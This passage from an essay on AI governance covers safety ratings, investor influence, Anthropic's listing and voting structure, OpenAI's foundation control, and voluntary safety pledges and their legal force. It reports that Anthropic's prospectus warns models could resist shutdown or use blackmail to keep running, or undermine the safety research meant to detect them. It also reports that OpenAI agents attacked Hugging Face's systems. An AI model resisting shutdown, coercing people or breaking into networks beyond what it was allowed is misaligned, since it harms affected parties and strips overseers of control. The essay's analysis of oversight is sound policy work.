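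The last of these findings has not held up. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) used better data and traced the apparent improvement to a huge salmonella outbreak in southern California before the grades began. Illness fell just as much in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. The grades may well have changed where people ate and how restaurants performed in inspections, but there is no good evidence that they made people healthier. An AI label could likewise fail to improve safety if developers merely learned to pass its tests.

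The AI Safety Index is the closest equivalent to a hygiene grade for frontier developers. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asks a panel of experts to grade companies' safety practices for the index. The table compares its grades from December 2025 with the use of each company's assistant in Zou's survey six months later.

| Company and assistant | Safety grade | Used in the past month | Main assistant |
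|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude | C+ | 34% | 7% |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | C+ | 86% | 58% |
| Google, Gemini | C | 77% | 25% |
| xAI, Grok | D | 20% | 2% |
| Meta, Meta AI | D | 21% | 1% |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek | D | 10% | 1% |

The three companies with the best grades provide the main assistant for about 91% of users. That is weak evidence that anyone acts on the grades, because these companies are also among the best known and have some of the most capable models. ChatGPT and Claude had the same grade, but eight times as many people mainly used ChatGPT as Claude.

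Zou's respondents trusted some companies more than others. Among those who ranked both, 59% put Claude above ChatGPT and 60% put ChatGPT above Gemini. But these opinions seem to depend mostly on experience. Among Claude's users, 76% ranked it as one of their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who knew of it but didn't use it. Zou concludes that people come to trust Claude by using it, although some may have chosen it because they already trusted it. Either way, people learn little from using an assistant about how its developer protects the model from theft or tests it for dangerous capabilities.

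Ratings of specific behaviour may be easier to understand and check than an overall grade. In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested whether ten chatbots would help someone plan a violent attack. The New Republic reports that Claude was one of two that consistently refused, and the only one that tried to dissuade the user. Researchers can run such a test without the developer's cooperation. To test a company's internal security or an unreleased model, they need access, which the developer can refuse unless a law or a large customer requires it.

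A business can also act on a rating more easily than an individual can, by writing a minimum grade into its purchasing rules. It is hard to choose a minimum that is demanding but still leaves something to buy. A hospital group that required a B on the AI Safety Index in December 2025 would have had to reject every company on it.

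## Can investors push developers toward safety?

Developers commit to computing power years before customers pay for the models it will train, so they also depend on investors. Investors can influence them in five ways. Securities law requires a company to disclose its risks. Shareholders vote on directors and proposals. The price investors pay for new shares affects how much it costs the company to expand. Unhappy shareholders can sell their shares, and investors who lose money because a company misled them can sue.

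How much each channel matters depends on who owns the developer. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, and xAI belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* notes. Investors therefore cannot buy public shares in either one alone.

| Channel | Private company, such as OpenAI | Listed company, such as Anthropic | Part of a listed group, such as Google DeepMind or xAI |
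|---|---|---|---|
| Required disclosure | Little to the public, though large investors can negotiate for information | A prospectus, then regular reports | Only what matters to the whole group |
| Voting | Depends on share classes and contracts | Directors and proposals, unless insiders control the vote | At the parent company only |
| Price of capital | Strong when the company needs a funding round | Strong when it sells new shares or borrows | Weak, because other parts of the group can pay |
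| Selling | Difficult without the company's consent | Easy | Easy, but investors must sell their shares in the whole group |
| Lawsuits over misleading statements | Open to the few investors who bought shares | Open to a much larger number of buyers | Open if the statement affected the parent's share price |

On 19 November 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to list in its own right. OpenAI plans to follow in 2027, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026).

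### What the prospectus disclosed

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. CBS News reported that 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus describe risks. Anthropic warns there that models could "resist shutdown" or use "blackmail" to stay in operation. Models that help build their successors could pass on flaws that are hard to detect, and new models might arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate them properly.

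The prospectus also says AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan. Anthropic's models write much of its code and do a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it.

Few private companies disclose as much to the public as Anthropic does in its filing. But Anthropic gives no probabilities with its warnings and doesn't say what result would make it stop a project. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the costs Anthropic would accept for safety. Its passages on existential risk are brief, and most of the 93 pages concern risks to the business.

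Securities law encourages this emphasis because it generally requires companies to disclose what is "material", meaning what a reasonable investor would consider important. Harm to strangers is material only if it could affect the company's value. Suppose criminals use Claude to steal $50 million and nobody can trace the fraud to the model. The victims' loss equals about 0.14% of Anthropic's annual revenue, and Anthropic loses nothing, so its investors would have little reason to consider the theft important.

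The SEC is moving towards requiring less disclosure. In May 2026 it proposed abolishing its climate disclosure rules, saying that disclosure duties should "avoid the practical effect of dictating corporate behavior" (Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026)). Its chairman, Paul Atkins, has also raised the idea of letting companies omit required information if it isn't material (Katz, Tetelbaum and Braswell's *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime* (2026)). Under that approach, the SEC is unlikely to require reports on AI incidents that harm only third parties.

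### Four people can outvote everyone else

Anthropic's public investors hold Class A shares, which carry one vote each. The seven co-founders control a single Class F share through a company called Founder LLC. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters no matter how many other shares Anthropic issues, and all the Class A shares together carry the remaining 49.9% (Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*).

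The founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* explains. Four of the seven can therefore defeat a shareholder proposal that every outside investor supports.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial interest in the company, can elect and remove a majority of its board through a special share of their own. The Trust doesn't run the company and cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei (NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). To remove him, it would have to elect directors willing to dismiss him.

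The Trust's independence also has limits. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), written before the prospectus was public, describes a "kill switch" that lets a supermajority of shareholders abolish the Trust and remove its directors. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the Trust if employees support them. Employees vote on such matters through another class of shares, mostly in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. If he is right, the people best able to remove the Trust work for the company it is supposed to supervise.

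The Trust will become more powerful when most of the founders have left and their special share expires. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), the board will then divide into three groups of directors who serve three-year terms, so each year shareholders could replace only about a third of the directors they elect. Mowshowitz doubts that the Trust will do much for AI safety in particular, because he thinks its members are better suited to general corporate governance.

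These arrangements protect Anthropic's leaders from shareholders who want more profit, but also from those who want more safety. That may be beneficial on balance under current management. If the founders became less careful, outside investors could not stop them by voting.

Anthropic's shareholders have an unusual legal right because it is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue directors who fail to do this if they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. While Anthropic was private, a 2% stake would have cost $30 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. At the listing price of $83, about 24,100 shares are enough. But courts defer to any informed and disinterested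 decision that a sensible person might have made, and people harmed by AI cannot sue under this rule unless they own enough shares.

### Control by a foundation

OpenAI's main business is also a public benefit corporation, but the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls it. The Foundation appoints every director and can veto major transactions. Its Safety and Security Committee can block anything the business does that relates to safety and security. Investors have no mechanism for ending the Foundation's control.

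The attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed OpenAI to adopt this structure in October 2025 in return for several commitments. On safety and security, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's committee can require safeguards, including stopping a release. These commitments give the attorneys general influence over OpenAI that they don't have over Anthropic.

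Fried and Reiter think the separation between the OpenAI Foundation and the business is weak, because all but one of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Fried also said in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the agreement if the structure made its shares hard to sell. Investors could then weaken the safeguards before buying any public shares.

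Fried and Reiter argue that independent guardians may defeat their own purpose by doing too much, although the usual fear is that they will do too little. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, apparently in part over safety. About 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. The directors who had dismissed him lost most of their influence, and several safety-minded researchers later left to start rival companies.

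Their other example is Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors decided in 2021 to end sales in Israeli-occupied territory, against the wishes of its owner, Unilever. Several American states sold Unilever investments in protest. Unilever then overruled the directors and gave its Israeli licensee permanent rights.

In both cases, the guardians had the formal power to decide but lacked the support to make the decision last. Two cases are not much evidence, though, and nobody knows how safe OpenAI would be now if its board had never acted. OpenAI's employees held valuable shares, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* points out, so a safety decision that threatened the company's value also threatened their own money. Anthropic's employees are in the same position, and the Trust has not yet faced a dispute of this kind.

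### What did the demand for Anthropic's shares show?

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised by going public. It had first offered the shares at $70 to $78. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), they opened at $111.50 and closed at just over $97, about 17% above the listing price. The main American share indexes fell to seven-month lows that day.

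Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for a benefit corporation. Any such discount did not prevent a very successful sale. The sale also shows that investors will put enormous sums into a developer that warns of human extinction and gives them almost no control.

Investment in Anthropic doesn't show that investors were paying for safety. Some may have liked the company's caution, while others may have expected commercial pressure to overcome it. Separating these motives would require comparing Anthropic's price with that of an otherwise identical company with weaker safeguards, and no such company exists.

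Some of the demand had little to do with buyers' opinions of Anthropic. The analytics firm Intropic estimated that index funds, which buy every company in a stock market index, would buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year. Other buyers may have feared missing a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company. Another $26 billion came from a private sale to seven technology companies, including Nvidia, Broadcom and TSMC. These companies supply chips or other things the AI industry needs, so they have reason to want Anthropic to expand quickly.

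Share prices are also a poor guide to the risk of extinction. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. If that happened, Anthropic's shares would be worthless, but so would government bonds and cash. A selfish investor therefore has no reason to prefer bonds to Anthropic because of this risk, whether it is 1% or 25%. Investors should care more about a smaller disaster that bankrupts Anthropic but not the rest of the economy, because they can avoid that loss by owning something else.

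### How much does a lower share price hurt?

If safety concerns had made investors pay 10% less, Anthropic would have raised about $8 billion less, or it could have sold another 109 million shares, about 0.6% of the company, to raise the same amount. The discount wouldn't persuade the existing owners to run a safety test if the test would delay a model worth more to them than that 0.6%.

Anthropic also had $131 billion on hand before the sale, so it could have waited for a better price. A start-up with three months' cash left would be under much more pressure to meet investors' demands. Investors therefore have the most influence over the price of capital early in a company's life, when private investors can make a safety policy or a board seat a condition of funding.

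Lenders might eventually have more influence over Anthropic than shareholders do. The company has almost $900 billion in computing commitments and hopes to borrow in the future. A lender receives only the loan and interest, however successful the company becomes, so it has more reason than a shareholder to worry about accidents. If better safety reduced the interest rate on a $100 billion loan by one percentage point, Anthropic would save $1 billion a year. But the lender, like an insurer with a policy limit, would have no reason to worry about harm beyond the amount that would bankrupt Anthropic.

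Selling existing shares doesn't take any money from the company. It lowers the share price only if other investors demand a discount to buy them, and the discount they need is usually small. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021) that ethical investors' sales had changed companies' cost of capital too little to affect what the companies did. The effect depends partly on how easily other investors can find a substitute for the shares, so it might be somewhat larger for Anthropic, the only frontier developer with a listing of its own. But the first-day demand for its shares suggests there would be plenty of buyers.

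### Shareholder votes on AI

Shareholders who keep their shares can try to change the company's policy. Under the SEC's Rule 14a-8, someone who has owned at least $25,000 of shares for a year, or a smaller amount for longer, can send the company a proposal. The company must include it in the documents for its annual meeting unless one of 13 exceptions applies. Shareholders' vote on the proposal is usually advisory, but support from a large minority can embarrass the directors into negotiating.

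Votes at four technology companies in 2024 show how much support AI proposals can attract:

| Company | Proposal | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | 37.5% |
| Netflix | Report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | About 43% |
| Microsoft | Report on the risks of how it obtains training data | About 36% |
| Meta | Report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | About 17% |

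All four proposals failed. The figure for Meta is misleading because its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls about 61% of the votes. Other shareholders cast roughly half of their votes for the proposal, so his control of the company was the main obstacle. The same could happen at Anthropic, where a vote could show what outside investors think without changing anything.

None of these proposals addressed whether a model could help make a weapon or escape its developer's control. It is also much easier for investors to support a report on training data or misinformation than to ask a company to delay a profitable product.

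Ignoring shareholders' safety concerns can be expensive. The Straits Times reported that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety, after resisting shareholder proposals on the subject for years. The proposals might have served as an early warning, although we can't know whether adopting them would have prevented the harm.

### The SEC's plan to abolish the rule

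By one count, shareholder proposals at American companies fell from 951 to about 789 in 2026. A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026) gives a lower count of 627, down 19%. Proposals on social issues, the category closest to most AI proposals, fell by about a third.

One likely reason is that SEC staff no longer tell companies whether they agree that an exception lets them leave out a shareholder proposal. They still did in January 2024, when they refused to back Apple's attempt to leave out the AI proposal. The SEC largely stopped giving these opinions in November 2025 and ended the process until further notice in August 2026, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Fully Withdraws from Rule 14a-8 Shareholder Proposal No-Action Process* (2026).

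If a company leaves a shareholder's proposal out of its proxy statement, the shareholder now has to go to court to challenge the decision. Shareholders did this six times in the 2026 proxy season. Some New York pension funds sued AT&T over a proposal on workforce diversity, and the company quickly agreed to include it. A small investor might not be able to afford such a case.

On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8. It argues that the rule exceeds the agency's powers and intrudes on state law, and that shareholder proposals now cost companies a lot and rarely win a majority (Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescission Of Rule 14a-8* (2026)). The low number of majority votes is a weak reason to abolish the rule, because a proposal can succeed without a majority. Many shareholders withdraw their proposals after reaching an agreement with the company.

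Public comments closed on 20 November, and the rule was still in force at the end of the month. In *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements* (2026), Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner thinks the SEC will probably approve the change, since all its current members are Republicans, but says that opponents may sue. A&O Shearman thinks the 2027 annual meetings will probably take place under the existing rule.

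Someone who bought Anthropic shares at the listing cannot qualify to make a shareholder proposal before November 2027, and by then the SEC may have rescinded Rule 14a-8, which governs these proposals. Shareholders would then have to rely on state law and each company's bylaws, and would often have to pay to contact other investors themselves. The SEC's staff has also approved, subject to conditions, programmes in which small investors give standing instructions to vote as management recommends (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *In A Historic Change, SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8* (2026)).

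### Investors who want more AI, sooner

Activist investors can also push companies towards AI. In late 2024 the hedge fund Starboard Value bought a stake in Riot Platforms, a bitcoin miner, and pressed it to convert mining sites into data centres for large technology companies. Such data centres supply the computing power that frontier developers need.

Investors can similarly press a bank or a retailer to adopt AI because its competitors are cutting costs. The company would then be a less demanding customer, with less time to examine a model and less reason to wait for an independent test.

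Most activist funds need to show profits within a few years, so campaigns for faster AI adoption will usually appeal to them more than campaigns for safety. Faster adoption can lower costs within a year or two, while more safety requires spending now to avoid an accident that may never happen and might mostly hurt other people.

### Should an investor who owns everything want more safety?

The best argument that investors might care about other people's losses is that many large investors are diversified. A large pension fund or index fund that holds shares in almost every listed company is called a "universal owner". When one company harms the others, the fund loses money on its shares in them. Madison Condon argued in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020) that such funds should therefore want oil companies to cut emissions even if this lowers those companies' profits.

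Suppose a safety measure would reduce a developer's value by $10 billion but also cut the risk of a major accident by 0.1 percentage points. The accident would wipe $20 trillion off the value of other companies, so the measure would save them $20 billion on average. A fund that owns 1% of every company would lose $100 million on the developer and gain an average of $200 million on the rest, so it should support the measure. An investor who owns shares only in the developer would oppose it.

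Universal owners also gain little when one developer takes customers from another, because they own shares in both. They might therefore favour a slower race in which every developer spends more on safety. This could be an advantage over founders, who gain much more if their own company wins.

However, a universal owner also owns the companies that sell chips and computing power. If the safety measure reduced their value by another $15 billion, the fund in the example would lose $250 million to gain $200 million, and should vote against the measure. The fund's calculation also leaves out most harm to people and businesses outside the stock market. An accident that killed thousands of people in a poor country might barely affect the calculation.

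Index fund managers have little reason to push developers toward safety, even when doing so would profit their clients. In the original example, the safety measure would make the fund's clients $100 million better off. A manager that charges 0.03% a year would earn an extra $30,000 a year, which would not pay for one analyst who could assess a frontier developer. Competing funds would get the same benefit without doing any of the work.

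Fund managers face political risks too. In 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest index fund managers, alleging that they had used their shares in competing coal companies to reduce output. A fund manager that asked several AI developers to slow down together could expect a similar lawsuit. BlackRock's support for environmental and social proposals had already fallen from 47% in 2021 to 4% in 2024.

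### The campaign at ExxonMobil

Universal owners helped change ExxonMobil's board in 2021. Engine No. 1, a small hedge fund, owned only about 0.02% of the company, but it persuaded BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street and several pension funds to support its candidates and won three of the twelve seats.

Engine No. 1 argued that the plans of Exxon, which had just lost $22 billion in a year, were bad for Exxon's own shareholders. The vote is therefore weak evidence that index funds will sacrifice one company's profits to protect the others. Exxon also kept expanding, and in 2023 it agreed to buy the shale producer Pioneer for about $60 billion.

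At Anthropic, a similar campaign could not win a board seat without the support of the founders or the Trust, because the Trust chooses most of the directors and the founders' votes decide the rest. Founders also have voting control at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX. Investors have more power at Microsoft and Amazon, where no shareholder has a majority, and could press those companies to set safety conditions for the Anthropic models they sell.

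Even with founder control, Anthropic's leaders have reason to care about its share price. At the listing price, the seven co-founders' shares were worth nearly $150 billion, so a 20% fall after an accident would cost them almost $30 billion on paper. They have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth from the company, but they presumably still want that money to do some good.

### Lawsuits over safety claims

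Investors who cannot win a vote can still sue. If a prospectus contains a false or misleading statement about something important, the company is liable to people who bought the shares it covers, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Damages are based on how far the shares have fallen below the listing price. If Anthropic's shares fell from $83 to $73 because of such a statement, buyers of all 980 million shares could claim up to $9.8 billion.

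From the first-day close of $97, however, the shares would have to fall more than 14% before these damages began. Investors can also sue over later statements, such as a press release about a new model, but they must show that the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was. A similar rule against fraud protects investors in private companies.

A developer that called a model safe while hiding a failed test could be accused of misleading investors, as Boeing was. After one of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018, Boeing assured the public that the plane was safe, although it already knew of a safety problem with the flight control software. A second crash followed. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle the SEC's charges that it had misled investors, without admitting or denying them.

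Developers can reduce the risk of investor lawsuits by making vaguer statements. Courts often dismiss lawsuits over general assurances such as "we take safety seriously", whereas investors can check a precise statement about a test. Securities law can also penalize a company for releasing a product later than it promised. In June 2025 shareholders sued Apple, alleging that it had exaggerated how soon new AI features for Siri would be ready.

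Long lists of risks help protect a company from lawsuits, but not if the company describes something as merely possible when it has already happened. In 2023, the federal appeals court that covers California let investors continue a lawsuit against Facebook for warning that outsiders might misuse its users' data when it allegedly knew that the firm Cambridge Analytica had already done so. If a developer tells investors that its agents "could" break into another company's network, it has good reason to disclose any time they have done so. If it doesn't and its shares fall when the truth comes out, investors may recover their losses, but the company whose network the agents entered would need its own legal claim.

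## When does a voluntary pledge become enforceable?

Frontier developers have also made safety promises that no law required. These promises are soft law, meaning written standards and pledges that guide conduct but are not legally binding in themselves. A company that breaks one may be embarrassed, but normally nobody can sue over the breach alone. A promise can still gain legal force if a statute requires the company to keep it, a contract repeats it or a court treats it as evidence.

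### What companies promised in autumn 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which some news reports call the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* lists the four things each company promised to have:

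- internal controls that monitor what its models can do, and prevent them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

None of the four sets a minimum level of safety that a model must reach. An auditor could confirm that a company's controls work as intended even if the company designed them to do very little.

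Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The signatories accepted that it might later "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". In early December, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). A deadline makes it easier to see who has broken a promise, but it doesn't create a penalty. Developers might still hesitate to miss it, since the administration had already used export controls and a procurement ban against Anthropic.

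The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The official list in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Global News also counted Japan, which is not on the list, but probably did so because Japan took part in the meeting that produced the declaration. The United Kingdom and Sierra Leone also took part, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which lists all three countries as participants. The declaration is open to new signatories.

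Ten companies signed the Paris Call, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, along with four civil society organisations. BetaKit noted that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that also signed the White House accord.

Under the Paris Call, developers promise to publish their models' known capabilities, limits and risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate them, and build ways to shut them down. Governments promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm, and to open confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, but developers have nothing to comply with until an authority adopts a standard.

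Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. He cited the families of Tumbler Ridge, the Canadian town where a mass shooting took place in February 2026, as evidence against voluntary standards. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier without telling the police.

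OpenAI and Anthropic were also expected that week to join a charter on protecting children, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). The charter is separate from the Paris Call and covers independent evaluation of AI systems that children use.

### Plans for an industry standards body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American standards body that would test the most capable models before release. Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* reported that industry would pay for it and the government would oversee it. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google.

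The companies had first wanted federal oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The White House had drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed new regulation. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. This account comes from 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese article based on reporting by the American news site The Information.

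The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which was still only a plan in late September, would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors and define what each company's existing promises require in practice. The planners had not decided whether it would test models itself. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reported that it would probably launch in late 2026 or early 2027 and that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser, to run it.

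The model for SAFA is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the industry because federal law requires most of them to join, and the SEC oversees its decisions. Without a similar law, SAFA could penalise only companies that had agreed to join, and those companies could leave. SAFA's planners did not expect to assess Meta at first.

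Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the largest American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. His complaint has some merit, because a $5 million test that OpenAI could easily afford might exclude a small rival. Giving smaller companies and outsiders a say in the standards would help, but it would not give SAFA any power over a company that refused to join.

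### How a promise can acquire legal force

| Route | Who can enforce it | What they must prove | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-policy law, such as California's SB 53 | State attorney general | The developer broke its published framework, or made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | A fine |
| Deception law | Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and, in many states, consumers | A claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices | An order to stop; under some state laws, fines or refunds |
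| Contract | The other party to the contract | The promise was a term of the contract and the developer broke it | Compensation for losses, or an end to the contract |
| Negligence | Someone the developer's product injured | The developer failed to take reasonable care and this caused the injury | Compensation |

SB 53 comes closest to making a company's own safety policy binding. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with it. It also forbids all frontier developers to make such statements about catastrophic risk from their models. A developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

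An early dispute shows how difficult a breach can be to prove. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as having high cyber capability. The Midas Project said that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project could not sue, because only the attorney general can do so under the statute.

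### What counts as deception?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. To prove deception, it must show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and was material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. It doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead. In November 2024, for example, the FTC accused Evolv Technologies of exaggerating how well its AI scanners detected weapons. Evolv agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts.

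The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can fine one that violates an order. In 2012 Facebook settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises to users, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that settlement. A frontier developer that falsely claimed to have tested a model would probably reach a modest settlement first and face large fines only if it deceived people again.

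Deception law is also easier to apply to statements about the present than to promises about the future. A claim such as "We tested this model for dangerous capabilities" is either true or false, but a pledge such as "We will pause if our safeguards are inadequate" doesn't become deceptive just because the company later changes its mind. The FTC would have to show that the company never meant to keep the promise, or kept advertising it after abandoning it.

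On 30 September 2026, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide investigation. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. In an investigation, the FTC can demand a company's internal documents and compare them with its public statements without accusing the company of wrongdoing.

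It is uncertain whether the FTC would act on what it found. Duball notes that Trump omitted the FTC from his list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, saying the order unduly burdened innovation. If the FTC doesn't act, state attorneys general can do so under their states' consumer laws, as eight did when they sued OpenAI in October over its claims that ChatGPT was safe.

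### Contracts and evidence of care

A public pledge is not normally a contract, because nobody gives the company anything in return for it. American courts sometimes enforce a promise anyway if someone reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. A member of the public would struggle to show that they did anything differently because of the White House accord.

A customer can solve this problem by copying the pledge into a purchase agreement. If a bank's contract required OpenAI to keep an independent auditor, the bank, but nobody else, could sue or end the contract when OpenAI dismissed the auditor. The bank would have to prove a loss to get compensation, and it may not have lost anything, so a right to end the contract is more useful to it than a right to damages. OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California are also firmer than a public pledge, because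 it made them in exchange for the officials' agreement not to oppose its restructuring.

In a negligence case, a pledge can help show what the developer considered reasonable care, but neither keeping nor breaking it decides the case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried them. A developer that met every SAFA standard could likewise lose if the whole industry had neglected an obvious precaution.

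A company can also break its own rules without being negligent. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a woman who slipped on a puddle in a store cited the company's manual on cleaning up spills. The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had told the jury to treat the manual as showing what ordinary care required. The court reasoned that a company may set itself a higher standard than the law does, and that the law should not discourage this.

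A pledge hurts a company most in court when there is also evidence of what the company knew. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored employees' security warnings months before the Hugging Face attack, and that company emails show executives asking for faster testing. A jury that saw those emails alongside a public promise of careful testing would probably find it easier to believe the company was negligent.

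OpenAI already faces a class action over the attack. The plaintiffs allege that it broke a California law against unauthorised access to computers. They also cite SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, to argue that OpenAI cannot use its agents' autonomy as a defence. Private plaintiffs can't enforce SB 53, but they can try to use it to support other claims.

### Complaints under the OECD Guidelines

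The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, apply to every company. Under them, a company should adopt a human rights policy, look for harm it causes or contributes to, act to prevent it, report what it has done and help put right any damage. For a frontier developer, this could include checking whether governments use its models to track dissidents. But the Principles have no court or complaints body of their own.

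The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises contain similar standards and do have a complaints procedure. About fifty governments, including the United States, have agreed to promote them. The Guidelines don't bind companies, but each government must maintain a National Contact Point, an office that handles complaints. A union, campaign group or affected person can complain to it without showing that the company broke any law.

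One complaint about surveillance software took two years to go from filing to final statement:

1. In February 2013, Privacy International and other groups complained to the British contact point that Gamma International had supplied spyware that Bahrain used against activists.
2. The contact point made an initial assessment, which asks whether a complaint is serious and well enough supported to examine. It accepted part of this one that June.
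3. It offered to help the two sides reach an agreement, but they didn't reach one.
4. It examined the complaint itself and published its final statement in February 2015. It could not establish whether Gamma had supplied Bahrain, but found that the company's approach to human rights was inconsistent with the Guidelines, and recommended changes.
5. A year later, it reported that Gamma had made no progress on the recommendations.

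In 2021, Rohingya refugee groups also used the Guidelines to complain about AI that was already deployed, saying that Facebook's recommendation algorithms had helped to spread hatred against them in Myanmar. Others could complain about a frontier model in the same way, but a complaint against OpenAI or Anthropic might well go to the American contact point, which offers mediation and doesn't decide whether a company has breached the Guidelines.

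Some governments penalize companies that refuse to take part in the procedure in good faith. Canada can withdraw embassy help and other trade support from such a company, as it did with the mining company China Gold in 2015. Losing that support matters much less to an AI developer whose customers seek it out than to a mining company that needs permits abroad.

Soft law can also become binding when a legislature copies it. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive turns parts of the UN and OECD standards into legal duties for very large companies, including foreign ones with enough European revenue. In early 2026 the EU reduced the number of companies the directive covers and postponed its application until July 2029. The directive will mainly cover a company's own operations and suppliers, so it is unlikely to apply to what customers do with a model.

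### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

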